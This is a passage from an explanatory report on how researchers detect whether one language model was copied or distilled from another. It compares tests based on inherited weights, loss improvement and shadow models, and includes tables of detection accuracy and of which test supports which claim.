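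"Descended from" has two meanings in this research. A model can inherit another's weights, as the modified models in SetPrint's test did, or it can be trained on another's replies, as a copy made through an API is. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), which compares weights, counts models trained to mimic an original's outputs as non-descendants. A copy trained entirely on the victim's text could therefore correctly fail a test for inherited weights. Behavioural tests of descent can also flag a model as a copy when it only shares an origin with the victim. In the DuFFin test described earlier, a model from the victim's family agreed with the victim more often than any of the copies did.

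Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, look for the second kind of descent. They measure how well a suspect model predicts text from each possible teacher, then compare this with an earlier version of the suspect. Suppose the average loss per token fell from 1.8 in the earlier version to 1.2 in the suspect on text from teacher A, and from 1.0 to 0.9 on text from teacher B. The suspect's loss is lower on B's text because that text was easier to predict, but the larger improvement on A's text, 0.6 against 0.1, points to A as the teacher.

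To test the method, researchers trained models on the output of three known teachers and tried to pick each model's teacher from four candidates. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Method | Llama 3.3 as teacher | Qwen3 as teacher | GPT-OSS as teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared word sequences | 100% | 33% | 0% |
| Suspect's loss alone | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| Improvement over earlier version | 100% | 100% | 100% |

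The first row shows that BLEU-like scores can misidentify the victim. When GPT-OSS was the teacher, its students' text always overlapped more with some other candidate's text. The method that succeeded needs the suspect's token probabilities and a suitable earlier version of the suspect, which an outsider may not have. The researchers tested only models that had one teacher and were trained on its output in the last stage.

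Chen and Du (2026), in *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, use shadow models instead of an earlier version. They train some models on the teacher's reasoning and others only on reference answers, then check which group the suspect resembles. The p-value comes directly from this comparison. If 49 independent shadow models all predict the teacher's text worse than the suspect does, the p-value is 1/50 = 0.02. In their small test, the method identified every distilled model at that level, but Chen and Du knew both the teacher and the suspects' starting model. An investigator who guesses the wrong starting model could get a misleading p-value.

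### Which test supports which claim?

The table lists the tests that best support each claim about a copy. Access means what the researcher needs besides text from both models.

| Claim about the copy | Best test | Compare the result with | Further access |
|---|---|---|---|
| It does the task as well as the victim | Scores against human references or correct answers, or human ratings | The victim's result on the same inputs | References or raters |
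| It writes like the victim | BLEU or BERTScore against the victim's output, with a calibrated judge for differences in meaning | An independent model's score and the victim's score against itself | None |
| It makes the victim's mistakes | Shared wrong answers and probes of names, numbers and negation | An equally accurate independent model | Correct answers |
| It has the same distribution of outputs | MMD or rank-based test, with a distance if the test finds a difference | The victim's distance from itself and from independent models | Many samples, and the victim's weights for the rank-based test |
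| Its developer trained it on the victim's output | A watermark, or improvement in predicting the victim's text | Independent models with a similar origin | The watermark's key, or the copy's token probabilities and an earlier version or shadow models |
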